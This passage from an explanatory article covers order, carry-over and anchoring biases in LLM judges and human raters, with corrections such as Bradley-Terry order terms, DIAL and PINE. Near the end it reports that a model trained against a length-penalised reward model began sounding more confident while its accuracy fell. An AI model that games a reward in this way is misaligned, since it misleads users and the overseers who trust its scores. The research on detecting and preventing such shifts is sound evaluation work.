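| Judge both orders and average | Position bias | – | Balances the slots; a strong lean still weakens the signal | Twice the calls |
| Call conflicts ties | Position bias | – | Consistent verdicts are coherent; 46–71% ties in one study | Twice the calls, fewer winners |
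| Allow "equal" and assess each criterion | Position bias | – | Order disagreement fell 44–65% | Longer answers, possibly fewer winners |
| Shuffle the rubric's scores | Bias towards a place in the list | – | Helps mainly strongly biased judges | About three calls per transcript |
| Fresh context for each transcript | Carry-over | Not possible | Removes it; effect on accuracy unknown | Repeated instructions; cheaper for long transcripts |
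| Mix expected passes and fails | Carry-over | – | Verdicts still shifted by about 12 points | Needs items with known verdicts |
| Random or counterbalanced queues | Carry-over, drifting standards | Randomly ordered essays still showed the effect | – | Little, unless several people read each transcript |
| Hide earlier scores | Anchoring | Ratings changed when a reference was hidden, but accuracy was not measured | GPT-4.1 corrected about twice as many errors | Loses useful scores unless revealed later |
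| Ask for one verdict at the end | Recency | Order gap halved | Order gap fell by about a third in GPT-4o and 60% in GPT-5.2 | None; gives no step-by-step verdicts |
| Warn the judge | Anchoring, position bias | Training didn't remove recency | Helped with labels, not with scores | About 6% more tokens |
| Ask for reasoning | Anchoring, recency | – | Mixed; sometimes made the effect larger | About 18% more tokens |
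| Assign a persona | Contrast | – | Depends on the model; accuracy untested | A few extra sentences |
| Judge in pieces | Position within a transcript | Turn marks separated chatbots less well | Misses faults that lie between turns | One call per piece |

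## Correcting verdicts by statistics or training

An operator who already has thousands of verdicts can estimate how much order influenced them and subtract that effect, without calling the judge again. An operator with access to the judge's internals can also change how it processes two transcripts, or train it to ignore their order.

### Estimating strength and order together

The Bradley-Terry model turns wins and losses into a strength for each competitor. The log-odds that A beats B are A's strength minus B's. With an order term, this becomes the logit model used earlier, with the quality gap d written as a difference between two strengths:

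logit P(A wins) = s_A − s_B + b·o.

Software finds the strengths and the value of b that make the recorded verdicts most probable. Only differences between strengths affect these probabilities, so the software sets the average strength to zero.

Suppose the shop compares three versions of its support agent, A, B and C, and always shows them in alphabetical order. The version shown first wins 73% of the time in each of the three pairings, a logit of 1. Without an order effect, A's lead over C would be the sum of A's lead over B and B's lead over C, a logit of 2, so A would beat C 88% of the time. The three results fit only if the versions are equally strong and the order effect, b, is 1.

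Cai and colleagues give the general rule. The data can separate b from the strengths if every item connects to the rest and some loop of comparisons has a nonzero total. Each step from the item shown first to the item shown second adds 1 to the total, and each step the other way subtracts 1. The alphabetical loop's total is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1.

Suppose the shop compares a new version with A, B and C, always shows the new one first, and never compares the old ones with each other. Every loop returns along the same comparisons it went out on, so it totals zero. A fit without an order term adds b to the new version's strength, and collecting more verdicts only makes the operator more confident in the wrong estimate.

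The order also has to be independent of the quality of the particular transcripts. If the review page puts the shorter transcript first, and shorter transcripts are better in 60% of pairs, a perfect judge will pick the first slot 60% of the time. For two equally strong agents, the model would then estimate a position bias of about 0.4. Assigning the order at random prevents this.

Operators can't safely reuse an order term estimated on another task. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) fitted a similar model to 15 judges that compared short factual answers in both orders. The order terms ranged from −2.40 for DeepSeek-chat to +1.74 for DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. Claude Haiku 4.5's term was +0.05, whereas *BayesJudge* estimated it at −2.35 for summaries.

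### DIAL: many model judges and a few people

DIAL, by Cai and colleagues, ranks AI systems using many verdicts from model judges and a few from people. It first fits a separate b and set of system strengths for each judge, then drops b and keeps the strengths. This avoids the shrinkage caused by averaging win rates over both orders.

Next, it splits the judges' strengths into a ranking they share and their patterns of disagreement. It gives each judge a number for how strongly its verdicts follow the shared ranking.

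The third step uses the human comparisons. The simplest version estimates one number from them and multiplies the shared strengths by it to get the human strengths. Ranking 20 systems from human comparisons alone would mean estimating 19 free strengths. Sampling error grows with the number of quantities to estimate, so the simple version needs far fewer human labels.

However, one multiplier can only stretch or reverse the whole shared ranking, so it can't move just one system past another. If all the judges overrate the same chatbot, this version keeps the mistake no matter how many people disagree.

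The adaptive version can correct it, because it fits the human and model verdicts together by minimising

human loss + λ × model loss,

where each loss measures how badly the strengths predict that group's verdicts. A large λ keeps the result close to the judges' ranking, while a small one lets the human comparisons change it. DIAL picks the λ that should best predict each human comparison from all the others, using an approximation that avoids refitting the model every time.

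DIAL's margins of error include the sampling error in both the human and the model verdicts. It treats one judge's repeated verdicts on the same two systems as related, so a thousand of them count for less than a thousand independent ones. In the main simulations, its 95% intervals contained the true value 93% to 96% of the time. The intervals may be too narrow on real data, because up to 42 model verdicts concern the same two responses and DIAL ignores links between different judges.

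In simulations with 10 systems and at most 200 human comparisons, a ranking from the human data alone had a Kendall's τ of 0.75 with the true ranking, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The simple version of DIAL, which also uses the model judges, reached 0.98. But in those simulations, people and the model judges shared the same underlying ranking. When their rankings differed, the adaptive version reached 0.83 to 0.94, and a variant that also used the judges' disagreements reached 0.93 to 0.97.

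The study of political statements gave reason to doubt that a judge's order effect, b, is the same for every pair. Another simulation tested this assumption by letting b vary between pairs with a standard deviation of 1, which lowered the adaptive version's τ from 0.97 to 0.93. Human data alone gave a τ of 0.89.

For the real-data tests, Cai and colleagues collected more than 410,000 judgments from 21 judges on three sets of human preferences. For five order-sensitive judges, they then discarded 95% of the verdicts in one of the two orders. A fit that ignored order became much worse at predicting human choices, while DIAL stayed stable. On the largest set, with 20 chatbots, the human-only method needed 800 labels before it worked in every trial, but DIAL gave a good ranking with fewer.

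Adaptive weighting may not be the most important part of DIAL. A simpler calibration method, given the same order-corrected scores, came within 0.013 of DIAL's τ wherever it could run, and did better than DIAL with 3,200 human labels. The judges' shared ranking also did not match human preferences on non-English prompts until the researchers refitted it on those prompts alone. A shop with customers in several languages should check the ranking separately for each language.

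DIAL was tested on single prompts with two responses, not on long agent runs. In those tests it also ranked whole systems, so the shop could use it to find the better version of its agent but not to decide whether transcript 23 should pass.

### Correcting scores given in a queue

For human scores, the corresponding correction estimates how much each rater's earlier scores affect the next one. Zhao and colleagues fitted a model of this form to the Chinese exam essays:

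score = essay + rater + slope × (share of high scores among the last nine) + error.

The model estimates the essay's quality partly from the student's marks on other parts of the test, and the slope can differ between raters. The study measured the carry-over but didn't issue corrected scores, though they can be computed from the model. If four of a rater's last nine scores were high, and the exam board wants the score the essay would have received after only one high score, it would subtract a third of that rater's slope. That is 1.5 points out of 20 for the most affected rater and 0.02 for the least affected, so applying the same correction to every rater would make some scores less accurate.

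The model has no term for a rater who grows steadily stricter over the day. Zhao and colleagues checked only whether the size of the unexplained errors changed along the sequence, and found that it did not. A fuller model would add a drift term for each rater, multiplied by the item's position in the queue. Even without that term, the correction may remove some drift, since a rater in a lenient period will have given many high scores recently.

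This approach needs different raters to read the items in different orders, as the exam raters did. If all the shop's reviewers read the same queue in the same order, the model can't separate a transcript's quality from the effect of its position. Sorting the queue by date is also risky, because the correction could erase evidence of a real improvement in the agent.

It also needs many scores from each rater. The exam raters gave about 1,670 each, and the margin of error on one rater's slope was still about half a point. With 40 scores, the margin would be roughly three points, larger than the typical slope of 1.7.

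Wang and Pananjady (2022), in *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation*, propose a correction for a single evaluator who scores each item relative to those before it. Suppose a reviewer tries to guess each transcript's final percentile. The second transcript is better than the first, but she gives it only 67% because she can't infer much about the rest from two transcripts. The ninth is better than every earlier one except the second, and she gives it 80%. Sorting by score puts the ninth above the second, although she thinks the second is better.

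Their method converts each score back into a rank among the items seen so far, then inserts the item at that place in the list. The 80% becomes "second best of nine", so the ninth transcript goes just below the second transcript. In simulations and on data from crowdworkers, this often recovered the true ranking better than sorting by score. The method suits the shop less well if the rubric defines every score in absolute terms. For large marking jobs, Wang and Pananjady consider the standard practice of inserting items with known scores and telling raters when they drift to be effective.

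### Making the model read both transcripts alike

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, remove the order effect inside the model. Their method, PINE, removes the causal mask between the two answers, so each answer's tokens can attend to all of the other answer. Within each answer, the model still reads from left to right.

PINE also replaces the position numbers that the model uses to measure distance. For each token, it puts the answer containing that token last and ranks the other answers by how much attention the token would give them if position didn't count, with the highest-ranked nearest. None of this depends on the order of the answers in the prompt, and Wang and colleagues proved that the output is the same for every order. The method needs no training, but it needs access to the model's internals, so an operator can't use it on a judge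 available only through a company's service.

They tested it on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. The table shows the percent accuracy on the reasoning questions. The average column is the mean accuracy across the two fixed orders.

| Judge | Better answer first | Better answer second | Average | Shuffled order | PINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 80.3 | 66.0 | 73.2 | 65.3 | 73.4 |
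| Llama-3-70B | 87.8 | 80.3 | 84.1 | 78.9 | 87.6 |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 83.0 | 68.7 | 75.9 | 68.2 | 69.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 93.7 | 76.0 | 84.9 | 85.5 | 91.3 |
| Qwen1.5-110B | 90.0 | 73.0 | 81.5 | 78.0 | 86.2 |

The paper reports gains of 8 to 10 percentage points in most cases, measured against the shuffled order. That baseline looks too low, because a random mix of the two orders should score close to their average, yet for three of these judges the shuffled score is below the score for either order. Measured against the average, PINE's effect ranges from a loss of about 7 points to a gain of about 6. On the full benchmark, PINE changes the two Llama judges' accuracy by less than 0.3 points.

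PINE takes about twice as long as one ordinary call, the same as judging a pair in both orders. For Llama-3-8B, it was more accurate than combining both orders, by 4.4 points on the reasoning questions and 0.8 on the full benchmark.

When Llama-3-70B answered questions from 10 retrieved documents, PINE raised average accuracy by 1.2 points, but with 20 documents it lowered accuracy by 2.0 points and took about eight times as long. Wang and colleagues suspect that PINE's importance ranking gets worse with many documents. They didn't test long transcripts. PINE also keeps the order within each transcript, as it should, so it wouldn't stop a judge from weighing turn 4 differently from turn 16.

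### Training for the same verdict in both orders

A developer can also train the judge on pairs shown in both orders and reward it for picking the same transcript each time. The reward must also depend on correctness, because a judge can consistently pick the worse transcript. It is safer to reward the judge only when it picks the better transcript in both orders, which requires labelled pairs, such as a sound run and a copy with a planted fault.

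Training would cost more at first but less later, because a judge that had learned to ignore order would need only one call per pair. Cai and colleagues name *FairJudge* (2026) among the methods that reduce position bias through training. None of the experiments described here measures how well such training works on long transcripts, or whether a judge trained on short pairs stays consistent on long ones.

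### Consistent and still wrong

Removing the order effect doesn't help much if the judge's underlying preference is wrong. Xu and colleagues gave their judges sets of 30 short answers built from true and false statements, with exactly five entirely true answers in each set. Some answers contained authoritative-sounding phrases that added no information. For the five competent judges that most favoured this padding, an average of 61% of the entirely true answers ranked in the top five. Judging both orders and taking the majority left that figure at 61%.

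Adding a term for the padding raised it to about 85%. But padding, unlike order, stays the same in every comparison an answer appears in. The model can therefore add a fixed amount to the strength of every padded answer and subtract the same amount from the padding term without changing any prediction. In 48 sets of verdicts, the data contained no information about how to divide the effect between answer strength and padding, even with 26 times as many comparisons.

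The model therefore depends on the assumption that padding is unrelated to quality. The researchers made sure this was true of these answers. Among news summaries that people had scored, longer ones tended to be better, and the share of top summaries found fell from 52% to 43% after a similar correction for length.

Showing the judge the same content in a short and a padded version solves this, because any preference between the two must come from the padding or the order. The shop could make the agent's replies in one transcript wordier, keep every action the same, and have the judge compare the two versions in both orders. Xu and colleagues also suggest using the correction only if the corrected model agrees with a few trusted comparisons at least as well as the uncorrected one does. With 10 or more trusted comparisons, no harmful correction passed this test in 60 sets of answers, though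 useful ones often failed it.

### Can fixing one bias strengthen another?

In the padding experiment, the second bias was present before the fix, but a fix can also make another problem worse, as Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) show in *Reward Bias Substitution*. They trained a small Llama model to score highly with a reward model, and subtracted points for long answers. As the penalty rose, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at their original levels.

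Training pushes a model toward whatever the reward model scores highly. When long answers no longer earn higher scores, the model relies more on other features that do, such as sounding sure. Checking the corrected reward model on a fixed set of old answers can miss this shift, because the model's new answers are different. Lamparth and colleagues found that none of 30 published methods for reducing such biases came with enough evidence to rule out the shift.

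Position bias is less open to this kind of exploitation. A model in training can make its answers longer, but it can't control its answer's position if the order is random. Subtracting b from finished verdicts leaves the judge unchanged, whereas altering the judge itself carries more risk. In an early version of PINE, Wang and colleagues summed the attention each answer received instead of averaging it over the answer's length, which turned the position bias into a length bias.

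A developer who alters a judge to remove an order effect should therefore compare the old and new judges' flip rates, their verdicts on pairs with a planted fault, and the length and confidence of the transcripts each judge prefers. If the judge's verdicts will train another model, Lamparth and colleagues recommend measuring length and confidence in that model's new outputs too.
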